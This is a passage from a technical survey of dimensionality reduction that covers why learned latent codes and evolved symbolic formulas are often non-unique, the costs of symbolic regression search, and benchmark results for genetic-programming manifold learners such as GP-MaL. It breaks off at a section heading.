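Variational autoencoders often disentangle simple images anyway, and Rolínek and colleagues found a reason in the encoder's noise. The rotation argument assumes that this noise can rotate along with the code, but in practice the encoder outputs a separate spread for each latent dimension and no correlations between them. If the image is sensitive to changes in one direction of the code and insensitive to changes in another, the best noise is narrow in the first direction and wide in the second. Separate spreads can produce that shape only if the two directions lie along the axes. Programmers had chosen separate spreads mainly to save computation, which explains the word "accident" in the paper's title.

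Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, turned this into an identifiability theorem for normally distributed factors. The theorem assumes that, in both the process that generated the data and the decoder, different factors change the output in perpendicular directions and the strength of one factor's effect does not depend on the others. Under these and some technical conditions, a variational autoencoder that fits the data recovers the factors up to order and sign. However, training pushes the decoder towards these conditions only on average and only near the codes of actual examples. Allen suggests that this is why disentanglement is unreliable in practice.

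The perpendicular directions need not be the ones a person had in mind. Suppose the widths and depths of garden plots vary independently, with the same normal distribution, and the table lists only width, depth and fence length. An extra metre of width changes a row by (1, 0, 2) and an extra metre of depth changes it by (0, 1, 2), and these changes are not perpendicular. Adding a metre to both changes the row by (1, 1, 4), which is perpendicular to (−1, 1, 0), the change from swapping a metre of width for a metre of depth. A linear variational autoencoder therefore learns multiples of width + depth and depth − width in every successful run. Allen argues correctly that a result like this is not a failure of identification, since the rotated factors are just as independent and produce the same data, but a surveyor who expects one of the dimensions to be the width will not find it.

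### How much depends on the random seed

In 2018, Locatello and colleagues also measured how reliable such methods were. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of the variational autoencoder, six strengths of each variant's extra penalty, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds, which determine such things as the starting weights. Every model had ten latent dimensions and the same network architecture. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score each code for disentanglement in six ways. For each factor, one score compares the most informative latent dimension with the second most informative.

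The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Models with a good seed and a badly chosen penalty often scored higher than models with a bad seed and a well-chosen penalty.

Someone without labels could not tell good runs from bad ones, because neither reconstruction error nor any other label-free measure tracked the scores consistently. Settings that scored best on one labelled dataset did at least as well as random settings in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the scoring metric also changed.

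More recent results are better. Nelson and colleagues, including Locatello, proved that if a decoder nearly preserves distances, two runs with the same outputs must have nearly the same code, up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, because the distances between outputs then fix the distances between codes. To choose among the rotations, they use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes that make the code's coordinates as independent and as far from normally distributed as possible. This works because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves. ICA cannot separate several normally distributed factors, as *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) points out, so it would not help with the square.

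Nelson and colleagues measured how far each dimension follows a single factor. On four image datasets, ICA raised a plain autoencoder's average score from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. ICA did less well at confining each factor to a single dimension, scoring 0.40 against 0.59. The researchers also used labels to choose the settings, so recognising a good run without labels remains difficult.

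Their experiment on microscope images of cells shows that the choice of axes can matter in practice. They trained classifiers to detect from a latent code whether a particular gene was disabled, and tested them on new batches of cells. For the gene HCK, the score was 0.711 with the ICA axes and 0.668 with randomly rotated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both codes contain the same information, but the classifiers consisted of decision trees, which consult one dimension at a time, so the choice of axes can affect their performance.

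### Assumptions that restore identifiability

An auxiliary variable, such as a label or the time of a measurement, can rule out rotations. Suppose each image of a square is labeled with which of two cameras took it. Position and size both have variance 1 with the first camera, but with the second, position has variance 4 and size still has variance 1. For the second camera, the covariance of r₁ and r₂ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so the rotated dimensions are no longer independent. Only position and size are independent for both cameras. If both variances had risen to 4, r₁ and r₂ would have stayed independent, and the label would not have ruled out the rotation.

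*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) credits Hyvärinen and colleagues (2019) with the general result for nonlinear decoders, which requires the auxiliary variable to change the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. Sometimes such changes determine only part of a code. A theorem in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) shows that one block of latent dimensions is identifiable up to order and scale, but another only up to a linear mixture. A biologist could hope to name each dimension in the first block, but those in the second have meaning only as a group.

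Experiments that intervene on the factors provide stronger evidence. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews the case in which the inputs are weighted sums of factors that influence one another. Intervening on every factor at least once makes it possible to recover each factor, possibly mixed with its direct causes. If the influences between factors are linear and each factor undergoes an intervention that cuts it off from its causes, only the scale of each factor remains unknown. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows a much more general relation between factors and inputs. It is still possible to learn which factors influence which from data collected in several environments, but a learned dimension may blend one factor with some of its neighbours in the causal network.

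Sparsity, the assumption that each input depends on only a few factors, needs no extra data. It gives a different answer for the garden plots than the variational autoencoder did.

| Code | Independent dimensions? | Columns that depend on one dimension only |
|---|---|---|
| width, depth | yes | width, depth |
| width + depth, depth − width | yes | fence |
| width, fence | no | width, fence |

Among the codes with independent dimensions, (width, depth) has the sparsest links to the columns. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) proves a general result that uses independence and a sparse Jacobian to determine the code, except for the order of its dimensions and a separate rescaling of each. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) requires each factor to have a set of inputs that together depend on all the factors, where removing one input loses exactly that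 factor. The columns for width and depth meet this condition, because removing either loses one factor and keeps the other. For categorical factors, *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) also restricts which factors affect which measurements. It needs neither auxiliary variables nor interventions, and it determines the factors except for their order and the names of their categories.

The conclusions of these theorems depend on assumptions about how the data arose, which no one can fully check from the data alone. In the garden example, the table fits two sets of dimensions equally well. Assuming perpendicular effects gives the sum and difference of the sides, while assuming sparse links gives the sides themselves.

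### Evolved formulas are not unique either

Rotating a code leaves all distances between rows unchanged, so a search that scores formulas by how well they preserve distances, or the ranking of distances, scores {width, depth} and {(width + depth)/√2, (depth − width)/√2} equally. The search is more likely to find width and depth, because they take two nodes and the rotated pair takes ten. This preference for short formulas is another assumption that selects an answer, and it comes from the search rather than the data.

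The choice of score also matters. Uriot and colleagues evolved two-dimensional codes for the image segments using six different scores. For each score, the table shows the formulas from the best of 30 runs. It also shows the average accuracy, across all 30 runs, of a classifier that used only the code to recognise seven types of surface.

| What the search tried to preserve | First dimension | Second dimension | Accuracy |
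|---|---|---|---|
| distances | x₁₈ − x₆ − x₈ | x₁₄ − x₁₇ − x₂ | 0.75 |
| distances along the data's curved surface | x₀ + 3x₁₄ + x₇ | x₁₅x₁₈ + x₁₅ + x₈ | 0.77 |
| ranking of distances | x₁₈ | x₁₄ − x₁₇(x₅ + x₉) − x₁₈ + x₂ | 0.77 |
| ranking of distances along the surface | x₁₁ − x₁₅ − x₁₆ − x₆ | 0.767x₁₄ − x₁₈ | 0.74 |
| the code of a neural autoencoder | −x₁₀ − x₁₂ + x₁₈ − x₆ | x₁₂x₅ | 0.77 |
| the original inputs | x₁₁ + x₈ | x₂² + x₆ | 0.77 |

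Together, the six codes use 15 of the 19 inputs, and no input appears in all six. Someone who saw only the last code might conclude that hue, x₁₈, is unimportant, although the other five use it. The table lists only one run for each score, so it cannot show how much of the variety comes from the scores and how much from chance.

Some differences between formulas are superficial. Because the pixel count x₂ never varies, x₂² + x₆ is x₆ plus a constant. Other formulas look different but are algebraically equal, such as x(x + p) and px + x². In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) listed every formula of up to ten nodes that they could build from one input, adjustable constants and six operations. They found 80,407 distinct formulas and about 50 times as many expression trees. According to *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic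 Regression* (2025), up to 60% of the expressions that genetic programming visits can be equivalent to earlier ones.

Formulas can also differ algebraically and still agree on all the available data, as the versions of z with excess blue and with raw blue do. If every plot in a table is twice as deep as it is wide, width × depth, 2 × width² and depth²/2 all give the correct area. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) proved the general rule in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, while studying equations of motion. For any class of formulas closed under addition and subtraction, the data determine the formula only if zero is the only member of the class that equals zero on all the data. If another member does, as depth − 2 × width does for these plots, adding it to a correct formula gives another that fits equally well. Conversely, the difference between any two formulas that fit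 the data exactly is zero on all the data.

Their example from physics is a single wave that travels along a channel without changing shape. It satisfies the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a standard model of shallow water, but also a much simpler equation in which all waves move at the same fixed speed. A search that prefers short formulas could easily return the simpler one. In the Korteweg–de Vries equation a wave's speed depends on its height, so data on a wave of a different height would rule out the simpler equation.

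Noise makes the true formula harder to identify, because other formulas then need only fit the data about as well. Hauger and Scholl (2024) developed tests for uniqueness in noisy data in *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, with thresholds that indicate when the noise is too great for a reliable conclusion. Sparsity helps to identify latent factors, but it can make differential equations harder to identify. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) cites a recent proof that systems of linear differential equations with few terms have a positive probability of being unidentifiable, unlike systems with all their terms.

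*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that when noise allows many models to fit about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. This makes it more plausible that a short, accurate formula exists, but not that any particular short formula is the true one.

### An axis without a name and a formula with the wrong story

Non-uniqueness therefore harms the two kinds of encoder differently. If a neural code is free to rotate, a single axis may have no content that anyone could name. The code as a whole can still be useful, since rotation preserves distances and clusters, but the question of what dimension 3 means may have no good answer. (Sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful features inside language models, also find partly different features with different seeds.)

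An evolved formula stays readable even when it is not unique, so it is risky to treat it as a discovery about the data. If a code adds the raw blue level to a measure of contrast, that is a fact about the encoder. It doesn't establish that blue and contrast are what distinguish the images, and five of the six codes in the table would have suggested something else. A readable formula can make the wrong claim more persuasive.

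### Checks that help

The simplest check is to repeat the training and compare the results. With a neural encoder, one can match each dimension from one run to the most similar dimension from another. If the match is poor but a rotation aligns the two codes, the runs have learned the same space with different axes. Nelson and colleagues found this pattern in pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of their inputs. Independent component analysis (ICA) did not compare the two codes, but it achieved nearly 60% of the improvement in alignment that the best rotation gave over reordering the dimensions alone.

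*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a nuclear physics study, selected formulas from 25 independent searches. It weighed accuracy against length, rejected formulas that behaved badly anywhere in the relevant range, and, among roughly equal candidates, preferred those that recurred across searches. The neural networks trained for comparison were generally more accurate and more consistent from run to run, so short formulas are not automatically more stable.

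Measuring agreement in more than one way is useful. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the number of near-optimal models, how much their predictions differ, and how much the inputs they rely on differ. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that formulas with similar average errors often make those errors on different examples.

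One should simplify formulas before comparing them. Kronberger and colleagues used equality saturation, which repeatedly applies rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac, stores the equivalent forms compactly and picks a standard short one. It finds only the equalities that its rules can reach in the time allowed. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* describes a looser method, which groups expressions by their outputs on the data and replaces long ones with shorter ones that give nearly the same values. This can also merge formulas that agree only because the inputs are related, such as the two versions of z, and so hide the fact that the data don't distinguish between them.

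Tests outside the training range can distinguish such formulas if the new data break the relation between the inputs. If all the training plots were smaller than 30 by 60 metres but also twice as deep as wide, a 30 by 60 plot would not distinguish the formulas, because width × depth, 2 × width² and depth²/2 all give an area of 1,800. A 20 by 20 plot would distinguish them, even if both sides were within the training range, because the formulas give 400, 800 and 200 respectively.

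Getting the same result on every run does not establish what a dimension means. The linear variational autoencoder returns the sum and difference of the sides on every successful run, and a search can repeatedly return the same wrong formula if its operators and its bias toward short trees favor that formula. If the experimenter can change one factor while holding the others fixed, for example by photographing the same square at several sizes, they can see directly whether only one latent dimension responds.

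## What each kind of mapping can express and what it costs to find

A search can return only formulas built from the operators it is allowed to use. Uriot and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so their formulas are all polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x₁₄ and −x₁₇x₅. A neural encoder made of tanh units produces mappings that no polynomial matches exactly. With enough terms or units, both can approximate any continuous mapping over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. In practice, they differ in how many terms or units they need and how much computation it takes to find a mapping.

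### What small trees can represent

Multiplying two branches adds their degrees, so each extra level of a tree can at most double the degree. The depth limit of seven in Uriot and colleagues' search therefore caps both the degree and the number of leaves at 2⁷ = 128. Such a tree can represent x¹²⁸, but it cannot represent most quadratic formulas in 19 inputs, because a general one has 210 separate coefficients, more than the tree has leaves.

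The available constants also limit what a tree can express. If the only leaves are the inputs and the constants 1 and −1, every coefficient is a whole number, so a tree can build 3 as 1 + 1 + 1 but cannot build 0.767. Virgolin and Pissis (2022) point out in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that allowing arbitrary constants lets a tree express any polynomial.

Operators such as division, cosine and logarithm make some formulas exact and much shorter. For example, 1 ÷ x takes three nodes. Without division, the best cubic polynomial for x between 1 and 3 takes 13 nodes and is wrong by up to 0.006, which is good enough for many purposes. Outside that range it fails badly, giving about −40 instead of 0.1 at x = 10.

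### Why more operators can give worse results

Uriot and colleagues repeated their experiments with cosine and logarithm added to the set of operators, and the results were significantly worse. The larger set still allows every polynomial, so the best possible fit to the training data cannot have been worse. The search must have either failed to find formulas that fit as well as before or found ones that worked less well on new data.

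With the four garden measurements as leaves, the three arithmetic operators can form 35,764 different trees of up to seven nodes. Adding cosine and logarithm raises the number to 133,708, and the gap widens for larger trees. A population of 1,000 evolving for 100 generations scores about 100,000 candidates, many of them duplicates. If the extra operators are of little use for the data, a large share of those candidates will be worse formulas.

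A set of operators can also be too narrow. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* limited its formulas to 20 nodes, the four arithmetic operations and powers up to the fourth, with strict rules on nesting. These formulas reproduced a simulation of colliding nuclei about as accurately as neural networks. But in the reverse task, recovering the stiffness of nuclear matter from the simulated results, the networks were consistently better. The physicists suspect the restricted formulas may not suit that relationship.

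### Sharing intermediate results

A network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, provided it has enough units and their activation function is not a polynomial. This universal approximation theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will be small or that training will find the right weights. Polynomials, which trees can represent, have a similar guarantee, so the theorem gives networks no advantage over trees in principle.

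Networks are more compact than expression trees because every unit in one layer can feed every unit in the next. In an expression tree, each node has only one parent, so a value used in two branches has to appear twice. The table shows the effect for an encoder with 19 inputs, one output and ten tanh units in each intermediate layer.

| Intermediate layers | Parameters in the network | Nodes in the equivalent tree |
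|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 811 |
| 2 | 321 | 8,151 |
| 3 | 431 | 81,551 |

Each new layer adds 110 parameters to the network but makes the tree about ten times larger, because each of the ten new units needs its own copy of everything below it.

Formulas can reuse intermediate results too if the search stores them as graphs. For example, x⁸ takes 15 nodes as a tree, but a graph needs only three multiplications, because it can compute x², square it to get x⁴, and square that. Cartesian genetic programming evolves such graphs. In *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max*, Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026) studied how quickly this method can build the largest possible number from one constant, using only addition and multiplication within a limited number of levels. With ten levels, the best tree has 2,047 nodes, but its two halves are identical at every level, so a graph needs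 only ten operations.

A simple graph search provably needs at most on the order of (log n)⁹ attempts on average, where n is the size of the best tree. A comparable tree search needs on the order of n log n. This is an exponential improvement as n grows, but the bound is loose. Ignoring constant factors, it is smaller than n log n only when the trees are more than 40 levels deep. The problem used in the proof also suits graphs unusually well because it rewards repetition, whereas a formula such as x₁₁ + x₈ has no repeated parts for a graph to share.

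### Finding the best formula is NP-hard

Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard. A method that always found the best formula quickly could therefore also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

The proof starts from the puzzle of whether you can reach a target by adding given whole numbers, using each as often as you like. With 6, 10 and 15, you can reach 31 (6 + 10 + 15) but not 29. The puzzle becomes a symbolic regression problem if the data is a single row, with 6, 10 and 15 as the inputs and 29 as the correct output, and the search can use only addition. Every candidate formula is then a sum such as x₁ + x₁ + x₃, and one with zero error exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Any method that always found the best formula quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

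If the search could also use arbitrary constants, x₁ + 23 would fit this table without solving the puzzle. Virgolin and Pissis rule this out by adding a second row in which every input and the output are zero, so any added constant causes an error. In *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also conclude that symbolic regression is NP-hard. They represent all formulas as one large graph and relate the search to a known hard problem about connecting points in a graph.

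These results concern the worst case. The number puzzle is hard only when the numbers are very large, since otherwise a computer can list every reachable total. Users also rarely need the best possible formula. Virgolin and Pissis note that existing methods either don't guarantee finding it or guarantee it only within a restricted set of formulas.

NP-hardness doesn't distinguish formulas from networks either, because finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard, even for some networks with only three units. The important difference is that training a network can use gradients. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every weight and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Changing a formula from width + depth to width × depth is a discrete step, so there is no slope between the two to guide the search.

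*GenSR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes searching through formulas inherently inefficient. A small edit can change a formula's values drastically, and formulas that look very different, such as cos²x and 1 − sin²x, can have identical values. A candidate's error is therefore a poor guide to which edit to try next. The paper may overstate this problem, since crossover can preserve useful branches, but the problem helps explain why evolutionary searches need so many candidates.

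### Counting operations

Scoring a candidate can take more computation than evaluating its formulas. Comparing distances before and after compression requires calculating the distance between every pair of rows in the new code. For *n* rows, *k* latent dimensions and *P* candidates, Uriot and colleagues estimate that the computation for each generation is on the order of k × n² × P. To reduce this, they scored each generation on a small random batch of rows.

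The table gives rough counts for a dataset of 1,000 rows, each with 19 inputs compressed to two numbers. The four counts are illustrative and ignore constant factors and differences between types of operation. Each evolutionary search has 1,000 candidates and 100 generations.

| Method | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved encoder, distances between all rows | 2 × 1,000² × 1,000 × 100 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
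| Evolved encoder, distances in batches of 100 rows | 2 × 100² × 1,000 × 100 | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Evolved autoencoder, reconstruction error | 21 trees × 10 nodes × 1,000 × 1,000 × 100 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Neural autoencoder, reconstruction error | 6 × 461 parameters × 1,000 × 1,000 | 3 × 10⁹ |

The neural autoencoder has ten hidden units on each side of the code, for a total of 461 parameters. Training makes 1,000 passes through the data. For each row, a pass takes about six operations per parameter, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients.

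On these assumptions, the full distance calculation takes about 70 times as much computation as training the network, but using batches brings the two to similar amounts. Much of the difference comes from the choice of score, since a neural encoder trained to preserve distances would also have to compare pairs of rows. Comparing pairs also makes the number of rows matter greatly. With 19,019 rows, as in the largest dataset Uriot and colleagues used, the full distance calculation would take about 7 × 10¹³ operations.

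### Why an evolved decoder is large

Each tree produces only one number, so an evolved autoencoder for this dataset needs two trees for the encoder and 19 for the decoder. The Libras Movement dataset, which records hand movements in Brazilian sign language, has 90 inputs, so Uriot and colleagues needed 90 decoder trees.

A neural decoder also grows with the number of inputs. In the example above, each additional input would add ten weights and a constant. But all the outputs share the same ten intermediate units, so each output can use anything helpful that those units compute. An evolutionary search has to find it separately for each tree, without gradients.

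Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a score that needs no decoder, such as how well the mapping preserves distances. They can also train a neural autoencoder first and then evolve formulas to copy its latent code, though training the network takes extra computation. If they do evolve a decoder, they can discard it afterward, so a reader has only the encoder's trees to inspect.

### Measured time, energy and size

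The best measurements of how long a search takes come from SRBench, a 2021 benchmark for symbolic regression. Its tasks supply the correct outputs, so its timings are only an indirect guide to how long it takes to evolve an encoder.

Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, updated SRBench with 25 methods and 24 datasets, and ran each method 30 times on each dataset. They allowed six hours to choose settings and one hour for the final search, on a single processor core. They reported a total of one year, 43 weeks and five days of computing on one core, or a little under an hour for each of the 18,000 runs.

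*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, a thesis that reports the same experiment in more detail, found that some of the fastest methods used more energy than slower ones because they drew more power. Programming details also affected the results. PySR, a popular evolutionary program, had long running times partly because its language, Julia, compiles code while the program runs. Methods based on pretrained neural networks had an advantage because the measurements left out pretraining.

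Most methods returned formulas with fewer than 50 nodes, and some often returned formulas with 50 to 100. Formulas were rarely both small and accurate. The method with the best average rank for accuracy came 20th out of 25 for size, and only one method, Rils-Rols, was in the top ten for both.

Newer methods can search much faster if the model's size doesn't matter. In *Random Symbolic Boosting*, Ortega, Muñoz Contreras and Trujillo (2026) generate a batch of random trees instead of evolving them, then calculate the weighted sum of the trees that best predicts the remaining error. They add a tenth of that sum to the model and repeat with new trees. On six real datasets, the version they chose took a median of 0.33 seconds and explained 97% of the variation in new data. For two older symbolic methods, they cite averages of about 10,000 seconds (roughly three hours) and 100,000 seconds (roughly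 28 hours).

The resulting models had a median of 53,600 nodes. On 122 SRBench problems, the method ranked third for accuracy and fourth for speed, but third from last for size. Its output is technically a formula, but it is more than 1,000 times the size of a typical SRBench result, so no one could work through it by hand. The smallest models Ortega and colleagues obtained with other settings still had a median of 12,500 nodes.

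Shortening an overlong formula also takes computing time. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) describes a pruning method that removes unnecessary constants and refits the rest. The method took a median of 17 seconds per run, but the time grew as roughly the 3.6th power of the number of constants, so doubling that number makes pruning take about 12 times as long.

More search time does not always improve accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gave each method up to 300 seconds. Most finished well within the limit, while symbolic regression used all of it by design. Tripling symbolic regression's limit to 900 seconds made almost no difference to its accuracy on the retested datasets.

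### Using the finished mapping

A slow search may be worthwhile if the formula is used often enough. In the nuclear physics study, the networks trained in about 0.1 seconds, while the search for formulas took up to several minutes. The researchers then called each model a million times, as they would in a statistical analysis, which took a few seconds with the formulas and several minutes with the networks. At those speeds, the formulas would make up for their search time after very roughly a million uses.

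The six-input formula for z that Uriot and colleagues evolved also requires less arithmetic than the 211-parameter encoder. The formula takes five operations, while the encoder takes 400 additions and multiplications plus ten tanh calculations. But a modern processor can do 400 operations in about a microsecond, so much of the networks' time in the physics study was probably overhead from calling the software a million times. Processing many rows in one call would reduce that overhead considerably.

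The advantage also depends on the formula being short. An expression-tree model with 53,600 nodes takes far more arithmetic than this encoder. For someone compressing a dataset once to look at the result, the arithmetic needed to apply either kind of mapping hardly matters.

### Tuning the constants

In many recent methods, an outer search chooses a structure, such as a × sin(bx + c), and an inner search uses gradients to find good values for the constants a, b and c. Aldeia and colleagues found that most of the best methods in SRBench tuned their constants in some way. Uriot and colleagues instead drew constants at random and suggested gradient tuning as an improvement.

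Tuning can fail when constants appear inside a sine or an exponential, because the error then has many separate low points and the optimiser may settle in a poor one. The search then rejects a good structure because its constants were badly chosen. In *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refitted formulas that various searches had discarded. Nearly a quarter were better than the formulas the searches had kept, and in extreme cases almost two-thirds were.

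Wang and colleagues' remedy first separates out the constants that are easy to find. In a × sin(bx + c), once b and c have values, ordinary least squares gives the best a directly, so the optimiser only has to search for b and c. The optimiser also starts from several sets of constants that produce very different outputs. Choosing sets only because their constants differ can repeat the same search, since sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) are the same function. Wang and colleagues added this procedure to four existing search programs and improved all of them without changing how they choose structures.

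In dimensionality reduction, gradients can tune a mapping's constants to reduce reconstruction error or distance error, but not to improve a score based on the ranking of distances.

### Evaluating formulas on graphics processors

Candidates in a population do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can score many at once. *GPU-Accelerated Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Beagle Framework* (Haut, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests Beagle, a program that assigns each formula to a group of GPU threads and each row of data to one thread in that group. On a server with two NVIDIA A16 cards, Beagle typically scores a million formulas on 512 rows in under half a second. That is ten times as many candidates as Uriot and colleagues' search scored in all 100 generations.

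With so many candidates, even sorting them by score becomes slow, so Beagle sorts a random sample of 100 and uses it to estimate where the rest of the population would rank. For a population of a million, this is about 30,000 times faster than sorting every candidate.

Haut and colleagues compared Beagle with PySR and another program, StackGP, on 100 physics equations, with time limits of 10 and 30 minutes. A run succeeded only if its formula was within 0.1% of the correct value at every test point. Beagle clearly did best, but the other two programs could not use the graphics cards, so equal time did not mean equal computing power.

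The gain for dimensionality reduction could be smaller. Beagle compares each formula's output with a known answer on 512 rows, but a score based on distances would require comparing all 130,816 pairs of those 512 rows. Smaller batches would reduce the number of pairs, as they do on an ordinary processor.

### Searching with language models and learned maps

A language model can suggest plausible formulas, so the search doesn't rely entirely on random mutation. *GenSR* questions this approach because language models still propose one formula after another and may need many attempts, each of which costs money. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a search that gives a language model detailed feedback on its proposals. In a test on lung cancer data, it ran much faster than LaSR, an earlier method that also uses a language model, and had substantially lower error. Its running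 time was only comparable to that of other modern methods, so using a language model does not in itself make a search fast.

Li and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on about five million artificial equations, each paired with sample data. Similar equations lie close together in its latent space. Given a new dataset, the network identifies a promising region of that space. The search then samples points there, turns them into formulas, tunes their constants and moves towards the best ones. The encoder is a neural network, but nobody needs to understand it because its only purpose is to help find a readable formula.

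In *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (2026), another search through a learned latent space took tens of seconds per dataset, about a tenth of the time of most genetic programming methods, though the hardware differed too much for a precise comparison. Methods that use a pretrained network to write a formula in one attempt were up to about 30 times faster still. These times exclude pretraining, so pretraining saves time overall only when the network is reused for many searches.

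## Benchmark experiments on evolved mappings

A search over formulas is not guaranteed to find a good one, so researchers have to evolve some and test them. Most of the experiments come from a group at Victoria University of Wellington, which published the first method of this kind, GP-MaL (genetic programming for manifold learning), in 2019. Manifold learning is nonlinear dimensionality reduction that assumes the data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the table has columns.

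### Keeping neighbours in order

GP-MaL uses the neighbour-order score from the first section. A neighbour that keeps its place in the order scores one point, and one that moves scores less, according to a bell curve with a width of 20 places. A shift of one place scores 0.96 points, a shift of ten scores 0.62 and a shift of 40 scores 0.05. If the order N₁, N₂, N₃ becomes N₂, N₃, N₁, then N₁ has moved two places and the others one each, so the code scores 0.92 + 0.96 + 0.96 = 2.84 points out of 3.

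Sorting every row's neighbours for every candidate would take too long, so the program checks the ten nearest neighbours, ten of the next 20, ten of the next 40, and so on. For the image segments, it checks about 79 neighbours per row instead of 2,309.

Comparing methods by this score would favour GP-MaL, which optimises it. Lensen and colleagues therefore used a task that none of the methods had trained for. They computed codes for ten datasets without using the known class of each row. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines 100 decision trees, to predict the class from the code alone. The table shows its accuracy for four of the datasets with two latent dimensions.

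| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | GP-MaL | PCA | Locally linear embedding | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 3 | 0.955 | 0.764 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| Image Segmentation | 19 | 7 | 0.797 | 0.675 | 0.809 | 0.921 |
| Dermatology | 34 | 6 | 0.914 | 0.769 | 0.803 | 0.852 |
| COIL20 (photographs of objects) | 1,024 | 20 | 0.628 | 0.647 | 0.850 | 0.948 |

Two evolved trees did significantly better than PCA on eight of the ten datasets and significantly worse than t-SNE on eight. But t-SNE's task is easier because it doesn't have to find a function.

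The large leads on Wine and Dermatology may have little to do with genetic programming. The measurements in Wine have very different ranges, so without rescaling the largest ones dominate any distance, and the 2019 paper mentions rescaling only for the inputs to the trees. *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning* (Lensen, Zhang and Xue, 2020) retested several of the same methods, including multidimensional scaling, which places points to preserve the distances between them. Its accuracy on Wine was at most 0.73 in the 2019 paper, even with five dimensions, but exceeded 0.93 in the 2020 paper, about as good as the evolved trees. Its accuracy on Dermatology also improved.

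### Trading quality for fewer dimensions

The 2020 paper introduced GP-MaL-MO, which removes the need to choose the number of dimensions in advance. It tries both to preserve neighbour order and to use few trees. Candidates start with random numbers of trees, up to half the number of inputs, and mutation can add or remove a tree. Each run produces a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. A user can see from this set how much quality each extra dimension adds.

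GP-MaL-MO also measures the neighbour order differently, with Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the number of places that neighbour i has moved and n is the number of neighbours, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)) and cost = (1 − ρ)/2.

The cost runs from 0 for an unchanged order to 1 for a reversed one. For three neighbours that move by two, one and one places, Σdᵢ² is 6, ρ is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5 and the cost is 0.75. GP-MaL gave this order 2.84 out of 3 because it measures shifts by the absolute number of places, whereas the correlation measures them relative to the length of the list.

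Lensen and colleagues ran GP-MaL-MO 30 times on each of 11 datasets. On Wine, a single tree was enough for over 90% accuracy. On the four datasets with the most columns, accuracy levelled off at around 30 to 45 trees, or roughly 5% of the number of columns.

The artificial dataset Madelon was a useful test because its structure is known. Of its 500 inputs, five carry the information about the classes, 15 repeat or combine those five, and 480 are noise. Accuracy peaked at around five trees, then dropped quickly as further trees were evolved to preserve the noise. The researchers inspected the trees and confirmed that these used the informative inputs or their duplicates. Among the other methods, only PCA isolated the informative inputs as well.

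One code for COIL20 had 29 trees, and a random forest using it recognised the 20 objects with 99.1% accuracy. Of the code's trees, 23 were single pixels, and the other six used 24 additional pixels. The code depended on 47 of the 1,024 pixels, so much of its success came from selecting inputs rather than combining them.

The choice of classifier affected how the evolved codes ranked. Lensen and colleagues scored each method by roughly averaging its best accuracy under every limit up to 20 dimensions. With a random forest, GP-MaL-MO ranked third of six methods, behind PCA and UMAP (a successor to t-SNE). With a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each row the most common class among the three closest rows, it ranked fifth. This is probably because the decision trees in a random forest benefit when single dimensions are informative, as with the cell images, whereas nearest-neighbour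 classifiers depend only on distances. Later experiments rely mainly on random forests, so their results may overstate the quality of evolved codes.

Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2021), in *Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning*, changed the objective again to focus on each row's nearest neighbours, usually 30. The new objective penalises losing a neighbour from this group more than any change of order within it, and losing a close neighbour more than losing a distant one. Across 12 datasets, the new method was significantly more accurate than GP-MaL for every number of dimensions from one to ten. With one dimension on Isolet, which contains recordings of spoken letters, it nearly doubled GP-MaL's accuracy. It still performed poorly on some datasets with thousands of inputs, such as one with 12,533 measurements for each of only 174 tumours.

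### Six objectives tested on new rows

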